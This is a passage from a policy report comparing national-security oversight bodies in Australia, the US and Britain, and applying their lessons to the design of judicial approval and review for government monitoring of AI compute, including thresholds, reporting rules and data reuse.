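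The government must then present the report to Parliament, or "table" it, which makes it public. The original deadline was 15 sitting days, which could take months because Parliament has long breaks. Bret Walker, the first monitor, delivered a report on December 20, 2012, and Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, tabled it almost five months later, on May 14 (Dreyfus, 2013). The *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Amendment Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) changed the deadline to 15 sitting days or 30 days, whichever comes first. It also let the monitor work full time and issue special reports between annual ones.

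### How independent the monitor is

The Governor-General appoints the monitor on the government's recommendation, and the Prime Minister must first consult the Leader of the Opposition. A term lasts up to three years, and a monitor can be reappointed once. The government can dismiss a monitor only on limited grounds, such as misbehavior, incapacity, bankruptcy or unapproved outside work.

The possibility of reappointment gives a monitor a reason to please the government. Walker recommended ending reappointment, according to the Australian news site Crikey. The Attorney-General can also appoint an acting monitor, and the Act does not require consulting the opposition first. The second and third monitors, Roger Gyles and James Renwick, both began as acting monitors. *New INSLM James Renwick's year of acting independently* (Easton, 2017) reports that when the Prime Minister named Renwick in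 February 2017, the government said a permanent appointment would take 12 months to arrange. During that year, Renwick was reviewing the laws of a government that had not yet appointed him permanently.

The Attorney-General's role is a further weakness. The Attorney-General has been the minister responsible for the office since 2018, and receives and tables its reports, but is also responsible for the Criminal Code, which contains many of the laws the monitor reviews.

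### The early reports and the attempt to abolish the office

Parliament passed the Act in 2010, but the government did not appoint Walker until April 2011. Walker's December 2012 report made 21 recommendations, and the most important were to repeal three powers. Control orders let a court restrict a person's movements and contacts without convicting that person of a crime. Preventative detention orders let police hold someone briefly to stop an attack or protect evidence. Questioning and detention warrants let ASIO, the domestic security service, hold a person for questioning.

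A year later Walker complained that the government had not responded to any of the 21 recommendations. Barker (2014) pointed out in *Bills Digest no. 65 2013–14*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that governments had promised to answer Senate committees within three months and House committees within six, but had made no such promise to the monitor. Walker noted that ministers had also ignored recommendations that would have strengthened counterterrorism powers, which suggests neglect more than hostility to civil liberties.

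In March 2014, a new government introduced a bill to abolish the office as part of a campaign to cut regulation. It argued that the Inspector-General, parliamentary committees and occasional special inquiries could do the work. Barker found this unconvincing. Almost all of those bodies already existed when Parliament created the monitor, with support from both main parties, and none had the same duty to keep reviewing whether the laws were still necessary. The government also said the monitor would soon have reviewed every relevant law. The legal scholars Jessie Blackbourn and Nicola McGarrity replied that a law that is proportionate today may not be next year.

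Abolishing the monitor would have saved A$1.36 million over four years. Barker also argued that closing the office might make little practical difference, since the government had not answered its reports.

The government changed its mind in July 2014, while preparing new security laws in response to Australians fighting in Syria and Iraq. But Walker's term had ended in April, and the government did not fill the vacancy until December. In the meantime, Parliament passed two major security laws. One made it a crime to disclose information about certain secret ASIO operations, and the other extended control orders and preventative detention orders instead of repealing them.

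Parliament did follow some of Walker's advice. The second law also let the government suspend the passports of suspected foreign fighters at short notice, as Walker's final report had proposed. In 2020, Parliament repealed ASIO's detention power, eight years after Walker recommended doing so and four years after Gyles did. ASIO lost little, because it had never used the power, and the same law lowered the minimum age for compulsory questioning from 16 to 14.

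### When governments did act

The monitor's clearest success concerned a 2014 law that made it a crime to disclose secret ASIO operations. Journalists objected that they could go to prison for reporting on an operation even if they revealed nothing harmful. Gyles agreed in a 2015 report and recommended a separate, narrower offense for people outside ASIO that would apply only when a disclosure risked real harm. The government accepted this, and Parliament changed the law in 2016.

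The same year, Parliament adopted another of Gyles's ideas. People facing a control order sometimes could not see the secret evidence against them, so the new law let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the evidence and challenge it for them.

In 2017 Renwick reviewed control orders and preventative detention orders, which Walker had wanted to repeal, and recommended keeping both for another five years. The threat had changed a great deal since Walker's review with the rise of Islamic State. Parliament extended the orders for three years. The two reports show the value of reviewing a law more than once, but also how much a one-person office depends on its holder's judgment.

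The government can accept the monitor's recommendations without acting on them. In 2018 a Canberra court convicted and jailed a former intelligence officer, known by the pseudonym Alan Johns, in a case kept secret from the public. Grant Donaldson, the fourth monitor, reviewed how the law had allowed this. The government accepted his recommendations but promised only to "consider legislative options" once he had reviewed the rest of the law on secret evidence, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to INSLM Report on the operation of Part 3*. Dreyfus (2023) announced in *Tabling of the INSLM's Review into the operation and effectiveness* that the broader review had reached Parliament.

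The Attorney-General's Department's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor* lists eight government responses, but none to that broader review or to Donaldson's 2023 recommendation to abolish the courts' power to keep terrorism offenders in prison after their sentences end. Later that year, Parliament created a similar power over some people released from immigration detention.

### The 2020 report on technology companies

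The monitor's report on demands to technology companies is the most relevant to compute. A 2018 law gave Australian agencies three ways to get a company's help. They could request voluntary help. The head of an agency could issue a technical assistance notice, which orders a company to use a capability it already has. With the communications minister's agreement, the Attorney-General could issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to build a new capability.

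Parliament required the monitor to review the law after 18 months, and the intelligence committee also asked for a review. In *Trust but Verify*, Renwick recommended moving the power to issue compulsory notices from the agencies and the Attorney-General to a new division of an administrative tribunal. A retired judge would lead the division, and technical experts would advise it. The proposal drew on British practice, where a judicial commissioner approves such notices. Renwick was content to let agencies keep making voluntary requests without the tribunal's approval.

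The committee published the report in July 2020, according to Defence Connect's *Intelligence committee publishes trust but verify report*. The government doesn't appear to have adopted the tribunal, and the department's list includes no response to the report. Ministers may have thought they needed to answer only the committee's own later report. The monitor, who had access to secret material, had concluded that the officials who wanted the help should not decide whether to order it, but they seem to have kept that power.

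Renwick's proposal would suit some compute monitoring orders well. An order to install power sensors or change how a data center records workloads raises technical questions, such as whether the equipment could weaken security for other customers. A judge who hears only from the regulator's engineers would struggle to answer these questions.

### Secrecy offenses and the definition of terrorism

Jake Blight became the first full-time monitor in November 2023. Blight's 2024 report examined the crimes of disclosing or handling government secrets and found them too broad and too uncertain. One problem was that an official's decision to mark a document secret could replace proof that disclosing it would cause harm. Dreyfus tabled the government's response in November 2024 (Dreyfus, 2024, *Government response to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor’s Secrecy Review*). The Law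 Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, strongly supported the response, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Law Council of Australia praises federal government response to secrecy offences review*.

In 2026 Parliament began considering a bill to repeal secrecy offenses, and Blight commented on it in INSLM's *parliamentary submissions*. The Attorney-General's Department had already concluded in a 2023 review that many secrecy offenses should be repealed, so Blight probably deserves only part of the credit for the bill. The submissions also cover a telecommunications bill from 2025. Commenting on a bill lets the monitor influence a law before agencies start using it, when changes are easier to make.

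Parliament had also required the monitor to review the 2021 police powers to take over suspects' online accounts, monitor criminal networks and alter data. Blight worked on this review in 2024 and 2025. The department's list contains no government response on the subject.

Blight's last report concerned the legal definition of a terrorist act. Parliament had not changed the definition since 2002 but had made many more crimes and police powers depend on it, according to INSLM's *Defining terrorism*. Blight and office staff met well over 100 people and organizations. At two days of public hearings in March 2026, Blight tested possible recommendations on the witnesses, then published government departments' written answers to questions they hadn't been able to answer on the spot.

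According to *Law Council lauds report on Criminal Code’s ‘terrorist act’ definition* (So, 2026), Blight recommended, among other changes, making threats a separate offense and specifying when damage to property or electronic systems counts as terrorism. Blight also recommended dropping the separate category of religious motives, because a broad definition of ideology would cover them. The Lowy Institute's *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?* describes the case for a tighter definition as persuasive. It also points out that people who argue that terrorism has changed normally want wider powers, while Blight used the argument mainly to support narrower ones.

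Blight delivered the report on October 20, 2026, and the Attorney-General tabled it on November 19, a day before the deadline. Blight's term ended six days later, leaving the report without an official advocate until someone takes over. The government had not publicly responded by early December. The 2021 amendments require it to fill a vacancy as soon as practicable, but it doesn't appear to have named a successor, although applications closed in August.

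### Keeping compute thresholds up to date

A compute law would give such a reviewer regular work because its threshold could become outdated. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, developers could train dangerous models below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, while universities and small firms could cross it with models that are by then ordinary. A judge who approves individual demands has to apply the threshold in the law, and an inspector checks whether the regulator applied it properly, but neither is responsible for reviewing whether the threshold is still right.

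Australia's experience with the definition of terrorism suggests another reason for a standing review. Legislators find it convenient to attach new powers to an existing definition. Congress might set a threshold for routine quarterly reports and later use it to decide who must accept inspectors or obey a stop order. That threshold may be reasonable for a short form but far too low for an inspection.

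To review a threshold, a compute monitor could ask the regulator how many reports it received, how many it used, and which worrying models fell below the threshold. The monitor could then question companies in private about costs and trade secrets, and publish a recommendation. An outsider who had seen the confidential reports could also assess the reasons that the FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to publish every two years.

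In the United States, this reviewer would need an explicit right to see BIS's confidential export control records. The Australian rule protecting witnesses from secrecy laws would be a good model. But a power to summon companies could weaken the reviewer's protection against dismissal, so Congress might instead give the reviewer full access to BIS's files and let companies give evidence voluntarily.

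The reviewer would also need technical help. The 2026 recruitment notice specifies significant legal expertise, which makes sense for terrorism law, but a lawyer alone could not judge how quickly a compute threshold is becoming less useful. The Australian Act lets the monitor hire contractors and borrow staff from other agencies, including ASIO. Borrowed staff must follow the monitor's directions, but they may expect to return to the agency whose powers they are reviewing. A compute monitor should therefore hire engineers from outside the regulator.

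Speed is a harder problem. Blight's review of one definition took 15 months, slightly longer than Biden's executive order was in force before President Trump revoked it. A compute monitor could publish a short report on thresholds every year and save long inquiries for broader questions, such as whether the government should inspect workloads at all.

### What a reviewer of laws can't do

If an official at a compute regulator passed one developer's training plans to a rival, an Australian-style monitor couldn't take the developer's complaint, order the official to stop or punish anyone. The monitor could demand the documents while reviewing how the law works, but its report might come out a year after the rival had used the information. A compute law would still need an inspector to find such misuse and a judge to stop it.

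Even good advice about the law depends on a government that wants to act on it. Giving the reviewer legal powers doesn't seem to solve this. Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws has no formal powers and no staff, according to Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws*. Yet David Anderson, who held that post, called in 2015 for judges to issue surveillance warrants, and Parliament created the double lock within 18 months. Walker could threaten witnesses with prison, but he waited years for the government to answer him. The difference was probably timing, because Britain's surveillance law was about to expire and Parliament needed a new one.

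A compute law could create similar timing by giving each threshold an end date, requiring the reviewer to report six months before that date, and making the regulator publish a written reply before renewing the threshold. The regulator could reject the advice, but it couldn't keep the old threshold by ignoring the report. If the regulator missed the end date, the duty to report under that threshold would lapse, so the law should allow one short extension to keep a late reply from ending the monitoring by accident.

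## The four bodies compared on independence, access and results

The table compares the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in the United States, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC) in Britain, and the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) in Australia.

| | FISC | PCLOB | IPC | INSLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
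| Who appoints | The Chief Justice, from sitting federal judges | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Prime Minister, from people whom senior judges and a minister jointly recommend | The Governor-General, on the government's advice, after the Prime Minister consults the opposition leader |
| Who can dismiss | No president or agency | The president did in 2025, and the lawsuit is undecided | Both houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions | The Governor-General, on limited grounds |
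| Secret material | What the government files, and more if a judge orders it for a pending case | Agency records on request, except on covert action; company records only through the Attorney General | Warrant papers and agency files, with power to compel documents | Witnesses and secret documents, with power to compel both |
| Decides or advises | Decides | Advises | Decides on warrants, advises after inspections | Advises |
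| When it acts | Before collection and at renewal | Mostly after a program has begun | Before and after | After a law takes effect, and sometimes on a bill |
| Clearest change | The NSA and CIA rewrote their drug-trafficking rules in 2025 | Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015 | MI5 began stating in 2024 what period of stored data it wanted from US companies | Parliament narrowed the crime of revealing secret ASIO operations in 2016 |

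The FISC and the IPC could order the changes in the bottom row, whereas the PCLOB and the INSLM had to persuade a legislature. The FISC got its new rules within seven weeks, while Congress took 17 months after the PCLOB's report to end the phone-records program. But ending a national program was a bigger change than rewording two agencies' rules. The Australian case is the weakest evidence of effects on agencies, because the new law mainly affected what journalists could publish and required little change in ASIO's work.

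Some of these differences reflect the bodies' different jobs. According to *Strategies for Engagement Between Civil Society and Intelligence Oversight Bodies*, almost all overseers check whether agencies obey the law, but only some have a broader role in policy. The FISC and the IPC mostly check legality, the INSLM mostly reviews policy, and the PCLOB does both.

### Independence on paper and in practice

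FISC judges have the best protection against dismissal and PCLOB members have the worst. An overseer's independence also depends on who hires its staff, pays its bills and keeps its files, and legislators have often been less careful about these.

The PCLOB's statute (*42 USC 2000ee*) lets the chair hire the staff. If there is no chair, the remaining members can do it by unanimous vote, so a single remaining member could decide alone. The board can also borrow employees from other federal agencies for free. These employees bring expertise and keep the rights and privileges of their regular jobs, but someone who expects to return to the Justice Department may hesitate to criticize it. If an agency withholds a record, the board complains to the head of that agency, who must hand it over. The statute provides no further step if the head also refuses, although the board could tell Congress.

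Australia's monitor has a much stronger right to documents but can't keep them. Under the 2010 Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation in 2021, the monitor must agree with the head of the agency on how to protect secret papers, and must return them as soon as possible after examining them. A later monitor checking whether anything had changed might have to ask the agency for the same papers again. The monitor's pay is safer, because an independent tribunal normally sets it.

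Cutting an overseer's budget is an easy way to weaken it because a cut attracts less attention than a dismissal. Congress authorized $5 million for the PCLOB in 2008, rising to $10 million in 2011, but the statute sets no figure for later years. In Britain, a tighter budget from the Home Office has already reduced the IPC commissioners' working days by nearly a quarter.

*Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes two European cases in which an overseer exists in law but does little. Hungary's data protection authority can investigate the intelligence services, but it has to send its questions to the minister in charge of the services and rely on the minister's findings. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that this arrangement violated human rights law. Czechia created an oversight body under a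 law that took effect in 2018, but it was still not working five years later because so few people qualified. Members needed top-secret clearance, had to be over 40 and could have no connection to the services. A compute law could also leave too few people qualified if it required overseers to understand AI chips but never to have worked for a company that makes or uses them.

### Technical skill

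Most overseers are lawyers. An earlier study, FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), drew on an analysis of EU countries' laws and extensive interviews with experts. It found that overseers' limited computing skills and limited technical means of accessing intelligence data were a major challenge. Harm Brouwer and Bertold Huber, who held senior posts in the Dutch and German oversight bodies, acknowledged the need for more technical expertise in a foreword to Wetzling and Vieth's *Upping the Ante on Bulk Surveillance* (2018), a collection of good practices from 13 democracies.

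The four bodies have tried to get technical expertise in different ways. British law gives the IPC a panel of technology advisers. The FISC can appoint an outside expert to explain a technology, but only if a judge realizes the case needs one. The PCLOB had a computer scientist, Edward Felten, among its members until the president dismissed him. Australia's monitor can hire contractors for a particular review.

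Advice helps an overseer understand what an agency chooses to show it. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019) argued that agencies handled too much data for inspections based on paperwork to keep up. It proposed seven tools to let overseers make unannounced checks and partly automate their audits. Many of these tools need direct access to the systems agencies use. Some overseers were already using such tools, and other tools came from financial supervision and computer security.

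The FBI filter that left no record of searches for ten years is a good test of this proposal. An automated audit of the FBI's logs would have missed the problem because the searches weren't in them. A technician who could examine the software might have noticed in an afternoon that it wasn't recording them. A compute regulator could build in this access when it designs its database. The overseer's connection would also give hackers another way in, so the regulator should let the overseer read the records but not change them or copy them in bulk.

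### Refusing and investigating

Judges had approved the surveillance in three of the worst failures in the record: the bulk collection of phone records, the applications against Carter Page, and MI5's mishandling of stored data. Each time they had the power to stop it but lacked either the facts or someone to argue the other side. The PCLOB, an inspector general and Britain's inspectors later established what had gone wrong.

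Investigators often had to wait for others to act on their findings, as Australia's monitor did for years. Britain's inspectors had more influence over MI5 because the commissioners they worked for could demand better proof before approving the next warrant.

Wetzling and Vieth make a strong case for approval in advance. They argue that it can deter or prevent abuse, and that the people who approve requests learn from past mistakes and become more confident about refusing. The deterrent effect is hard to see from outside, because an agency that expects a refusal may never write the request. Comparing only known scandals therefore makes judges look less useful than they are.

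Even so, the evidence favors putting investigation ahead of prior approval if a legislature can't do both well. A judge who never learns what followed the first approval will probably grant the same request again. An investigator with full access can at least tell legislators and the public that something is wrong, provided the law requires publication. But investigation is a poor substitute for prior approval when the harm is immediate, as when an official is about to read a customer's private messages.

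Some European countries have combined the two powers. According to FRA, Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman, a post created in 2019, can order an agency to stop surveillance that appears unlawful. If a court authorized the surveillance, the ombudsman can suspend it and send the case back to the court. The judge then gets facts that were missing when the court authorized the surveillance, and the agency can't continue while those facts are disputed.

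In 2021 Germany set up a council of six senior judges that approves surveillance by its foreign intelligence service and supervises it afterwards. The judges serve for 12 years, so they have less reason than Britain's commissioners to worry about reappointment. But inspectors in a combined office may be reluctant to report that their colleagues approved something they should have refused. The Netherlands avoids this by giving approval and later supervision to separate bodies, but those bodies then have to share what they know.

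In the most drastic European example, Austria abolished and replaced its domestic intelligence service in 2021, mainly because of what a parliamentary inquiry had found. Few overseers will ever have that much effect, and the inquiry succeeded only because Austria's legislators were willing to act.

### How researchers have judged oversight

Researchers know much more about how oversight bodies are designed than about what they achieve. Wetzling and Vieth studied laws, official reports and court cases, interviewed experts, and tested their draft at two workshops, one with overseers and one with civil society groups. They called a practice good if, compared with practices elsewhere, it protected rights better, solved a common problem well or made clever use of technology. They declined to rate any country's whole system because they lacked enough information, and they warned readers not to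 treat a country's number of good practices as a score.

They also found no oversight practice worth recommending for the stage at which agencies draft their requests, even though the FISC's staff lawyers have much of their influence at that stage. The difference may be partly one of definition, because those lawyers work for the court that approves the requests.

The 2017 FRA interviews suggested that expert oversight bodies help agencies develop better internal safeguards. This evidence is useful because it comes from people who have seen the work, but many of them had a stake in the answer. Almost all the overseers said they could resist outside influence, while some lawyers, academics and campaigners doubted the overseers' independence and effectiveness.

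FRA's 2023 update found 18 different oversight frameworks in the EU and grouped most of them into five models, according to which combination of parliament, courts, expert bodies and data protection authorities carried out the oversight. It proposed judging oversight by whether the overseers' powers, money and expertise match the powers of the agencies they watch, and whether oversight covers every stage, from the first request to the final use of the data.

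Of the four bodies, the IPC comes closest to covering every stage by itself. The United States and Australia divide the work among several bodies, so a gap at one can leave a stage without an outside check. The PCLOB clearly fails the resources test while it has only one member.

These tests are sensible, but passing them doesn't prove that an agency behaves better. FRA regards good internal control as a precondition for effective oversight, yet collected no new data on it for the update. Official figures don't prove this either. France's oversight body objects to few requests and attributes this to the services' good understanding of the law, and defenders of the FISC explain its approvals the same way.

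A 2021 change in French law could also help show whether the power to refuse works. Before then, the Prime Minister could override the French body's objections, but now an objection blocks the surveillance unless the country's highest administrative court decides otherwise. If requests became narrower after the change, that would be better evidence than another comparison of laws. To check this, researchers would need access to secret requests from both periods.

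### What four bodies can't show

The United States, Britain and Australia are wealthy, English-speaking democracies with related legal traditions, and their intelligence agencies work closely together. They also borrow ideas from one another, so they don't amount to three independent tests. Their experience provides little evidence about how an overseer would fare where courts obey the government or journalists can't publish leaks.

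Britain also answers to the European Court of Human Rights, which wants independent approval of secret surveillance. The United States and Australia answer to no equivalent court. Some of the double lock's apparent success may therefore come from outside pressure, and a country that copied the British office without that pressure might benefit less.

Each body combines many features, so it is hard to tell which ones affected its results. The IPC has judges, inspectors, strong job protection and power over warrants, and no comparable British office lacks just one of these. The known cases are also a biased sample because a leak, lawsuit or inspection had to reveal them, so a country with no known scandals may have excellent agencies or very weak investigators.

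### What oversight costs

Critics of layered oversight argue that it slows agencies down, discourages lawful work and lets everyone blame somebody else. The best evidence that it discourages lawful work comes from August 2001, when an FBI criminal investigator wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack one of the planes on September 11. Colleagues said that rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations did not allow it. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that they had misunderstood the rules and that the investigator could have taken part. The rules had grown out of the Justice Department's efforts to satisfy surveillance law and the FISC.

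Nobody can know whether another investigator would have found al-Mihdhar in time, but cautious officials can clearly do harm, so the Justice Department's recent warning that agents may be avoiding legitimate searches deserves attention. Weaker oversight would be a poor remedy, because the officials in 2001 were wrong about what the rules required. They needed simpler rules and a lawyer who could give them a quick, binding answer.

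Delay is also a drawback, though how serious it is depends on the task. A few days rarely matter when a body approves an agency's rules once a year, but they can matter a great deal when a suspect is about to leave the country. Money matters less, since abolishing Australia's monitor would have saved very little.

Michael O'Flaherty, then FRA's director, denied that rights and security conflict. "Surveillance systems that respect human rights work better," he said in Irish Legal News' *Reformed surveillance laws ‘often still too complex’*, because respect for privacy builds trust and improves the collection and analysis of data. This is plausible where an agency depends on cooperation from the public or companies. As a general rule it is too optimistic, since some safeguards will stop an agency from collecting useful data, and legislators should admit that when they adopt them.

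Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, argues that presidents should choose their own teams because voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. This argument is strong for an agency that makes policy in public but weaker for secret monitoring, because voters can't punish a president for something they never hear about. An overseer that publishes its findings makes that punishment possible.

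Requiring two approvals can also make each approver less careful. A minister may sign a doubtful warrant expecting the judge to catch any mistake, while the judge assumes that the minister's officials have checked the facts. This is more likely in the British system because the minister and the judge consider the same questions. Wetzling and Vieth see a better reason for involving a minister, who can weigh political risks such as damage to relations with another country. A compute law that required two approvals could therefore give each approver a different question. An official would be responsible for deciding whether the information justifies the burden on companies and allies, and a judge for deciding whether the law allows the regulator to collect it.

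## Which steps of compute monitoring need approval first, and whether for a program or a target

For each kind of information a compute regulator wants, a legislature must choose between approval in advance and review afterwards. If it requires advance approval, it must also decide whether a judge approves a whole reporting program, as under Section 702, or issues an order for each company or customer.

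Several recent proposals concern a different kind of permission, one that developers would need from the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before a large training run, and that only those that submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an idea from Petrie and colleagues that would require all or most of a chosen group of governments to approve certain training steps. Nobody has put a detailed design into practice. A government running either system would have to check what developers told it, so it would also need rules for when its own officials may search records or enter a data center.

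### What makes advance approval worthwhile

Advance approval is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm. For example, an official who has read a developer's unreleased code can't be made to forget it. When the regulator can easily correct a mistake, such as by deleting excess invoices, a later review usually works just as well.

Intrusive collection also needs approval first, and in the United States the Constitution partly determines what counts as intrusive. A search ordinarily requires a warrant supported by probable cause, with some exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. If Lu is right that the warrant requirement covers encrypted data but not usage figures, a regulator would probably need a warrant for the encrypted data even if the compute law didn't require one.

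Whether to require approval for a program or for a target depends mostly on whether the regulator has specific facts about the target yet. Before any reports arrive, the regulator may know only that a customer rents a lot of chips. Thousands of applications for individual orders would then be identical except for the customer's name, and a judge would have no specific facts to weigh. Once the reports are in, some of them will have gaps or contradict each other, and a judge can assess whether a particular gap justifies a closer look.

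Trained officials can check a great many requests as long as each comes with its own reasons. Britain's communications data office handles more than 300,000 a year. But judges can't write careful rulings at that rate.

### Matching approval to the six steps

| Step | Approval in advance? | What one approval should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location | Only for continuous tracking | The tracking program |
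| Registration of large clusters | Yes, mainly for storage and sharing | The program |
| Identity of cloud customers | Yes | The program, plus one customer for some later searches |
| Reports of large training runs | Yes | The program, plus one developer for some later searches |
| Measurement or inspection of workloads | Yes | The program for identical sensors at every site, one site for an inspection |
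| An order to stop a run | Yes, except in an emergency | One run |

Sales records need no new approval because exporters already file them and they reveal little about individuals. Continuous tracking shows where a company keeps its equipment every day, so a judge should review the rule before the trackers are running. The main danger with a cluster register is theft of the list, so the judge should focus on how the regulator stores it and who gets a copy.

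Customer identities are the hardest of the routine records to classify. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. It held that a hotel must be able to get a ruling from a neutral decision-maker before the city can punish it for refusing, but did not require a judge to approve every request. A cloud company's customer list resembles a guest register. A yearly certification, plus a right for the provider to object to a particular demand, would go further than the Court's decision requires.

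A reporting program can turn into a search if the law makes providers look for things they don't normally look for. Lu explains that a private company can become a government agent under the Fourth Amendment when it searches customers' data mainly to help the government. Federal appeals courts have generally held that internet companies are not government agents when they voluntarily scan for child abuse images, even though the law makes them report what they find. Lu thinks the 2024 cloud proposal would also have avoided this problem because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A rule that ordered providers to scan customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

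Some measurement needs approval as a program, and some needs approval for each target. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests that software could monitor a targeted subset of cloud users for misuse while protecting their privacy. A judge can approve a general rule for picking that subset, such as everyone above a certain number of chips, but the regulator needs a separate order for each customer it picks out of suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other checks that can apply equally to every site, such as security cameras and a review of building plans for hidden rooms. A certification suits these checks, whereas a search for an undeclared cluster in a warehouse needs an individual order.

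Monitoring built into chips needs the most care when a judge reviews the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) favors government oversight but warns that such mechanisms could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that chips able to inspect computations for misuse could drive AI into an underground market, leaving the government with less information than before. A judge should therefore approve what the chip can record as well as what the regulator says it plans to read.

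### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 10 cloud companies with 4,000 large customers between them, and 15 developers that train models above the legal threshold. Each year the regulator wants 30 workload inspections and 2 stop orders. These numbers and the working times below are invented. The reporting schedule comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), in which cloud companies report each customer's total compute twice a year to BIS or to accredited auditors. The example assumes that developers also report twice a year, and that under individual approval each report needs a new order.

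| Decisions a year | An order for each target | A certification for each program | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reports | 8,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Developers' training reports | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Workload inspections | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Stop orders | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8,062 | 4 | 34 |

If a judge spends three hours on each order and works 1,600 hours a year, individual approval for everything would keep about 15 judges busy full time. A country could staff that, since Britain's part-time commissioners considered 6,543 warrants in 2024. But the judges would spend nearly all their time on customers about whom the regulator knew nothing unusual, and they would probably stop reading closely after the first few hundred identical applications.

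Individual approval of the 15 developers' reports would be easy but nearly pointless. Every developer above the threshold must file the same report, so a judge would have nothing to check except whether the developer has crossed it. Individual approval would be more useful for inspections, because each is justified by different facts about a different site. It would also be manageable, since thirty inspections a year is fewer than one a week.

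The regulator could also issue fewer orders by addressing them to the 10 cloud companies. It would then need only 20 orders a year, each covering about 400 customers on average, and each would look like an individual order because it named one company. The surveillance court's orders for bulk phone records likewise went to phone companies but covered the calls of millions of customers. A compute law should therefore define the target as the customer whose records the regulator wants.

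Certifying everything would require only four decisions, which is too few. A judge who approved "inspections" for the year would know nothing about the sites that inspectors later chose. And if the regulator lowered its threshold and the number of covered customers rose from 4,000 to 40,000, the judge would still see only one customer certification. To expose such growth, each certification could state how many customers it covers, and the regulator could be required to return to the judge if that number grew by more than, say, a quarter.

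The mixed design requires certification for the reports, and individual orders for the other steps and for some later searches of the stored reports. If officials wanted to run 200 such searches a year, another invented figure, the total would rise from 34 to 234. At three hours per order and 100 hours per certification, the work would take a little more than half of one judge's year.

The law also has to specify what happens when a judge's decision is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed government evaluation of models before release because the developer could release the model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. It points out that such a check is only as strong as the evaluators' staffing. Judicial review would have the same weakness if an inspection could go ahead whenever the judge took too long.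 A safer rule would let routine reports continue under the old certification for a short, fixed time but make new searches and inspections wait for the judge's decision.

### What a judge could test in a reporting rule

A certification is useful only if the judge reviewing it is able to find problems in it. In a compute reporting rule, the judge is most likely to find them in the threshold, the data fields, or the rules on how long the regulator keeps the data, whom the regulator shares it with, and who may search it later.

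Whether a threshold is wise is a policy question, but a judge can test whether it stays within the statute and whether every provider would apply it the same way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a formula for the compute a customer has used:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. A customer running 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilization for 30 days would perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order. A provider that assumed 80 percent utilization would report twice as much for the same work. The judge could send the rule back until it specified how to measure utilization, since otherwise a customer's duties might depend on which cloud company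 it used.

Vague terms cause worse problems. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which "critical" incidents companies must report. A yearly certification would give someone a chance to notice such a gap in the first year.

For each data field, the judge can ask which permitted use needs it. The telephone numbers and payment details in the 2024 cloud proposal help identify a customer but are not needed to calculate how much compute the customer used. A rule could leave these details with the cloud company until the regulator has a reason to doubt the customer's identity.

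Fields that ask for an opinion raise a separate problem. Lu argues that the First Amendment lets the government fairly easily require companies to report factual, uncontroversial business information, such as the date and size of a training run. Courts would probably apply much stricter review to a field that asks whether a customer's model could help criminals, because it would make the provider state an opinion. A judge certifying the rule could remove that field before any company had to sue over it.

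Accredited auditors could check the billing records and report to the regulator only the totals, or only the customers above the threshold. The regulator would then hold less data that it could leak or misuse, but the auditors would become a target for thieves, and some of them might have clients among the companies they audited.

A rule might require the regulator to delete a customer's report after two years unless it is part of an open case. The regulator could easily ignore that limit. MI5 gave false assurances about its stored data, which is a reason for the judge to ask for deletion logs and have an inspector check a sample.

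A developer could evade the threshold by splitting one large training run among several cloud companies and staying below the limit at each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore predicts that providers would need a platform for sharing information. A badly designed platform could let Amazon see what Google's customers were renting. The judge could require the platform's operator to add up each customer's usage across providers privately and send an alert only when the total crosses the threshold.

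A compute law might also let state attorneys general receive reports, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. Limits on the federal regulator's searches would then not cover a state's copy unless Congress extended them to anyone who received the data.

### When officials reuse safety data for something else

Many officials could use compute records. Tax inspectors could compare a company's computing bills with its reported income, immigration officers could look up foreign customers, and competition lawyers could see which small developers were growing. Some of these uses would be worthwhile, but the companies would have filed their reports to help prevent dangerous training runs, and Congress would have weighed the burden of reporting against that purpose alone.

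Governments have reused sensitive records even when strict secrecy laws covered them. In 1942 Congress loosened US census confidentiality for the war, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and judges have disagreed about whether tax law allowed such sharing. The FBI did the same on a smaller scale when it searched its intelligence data for murder victims and protesters.

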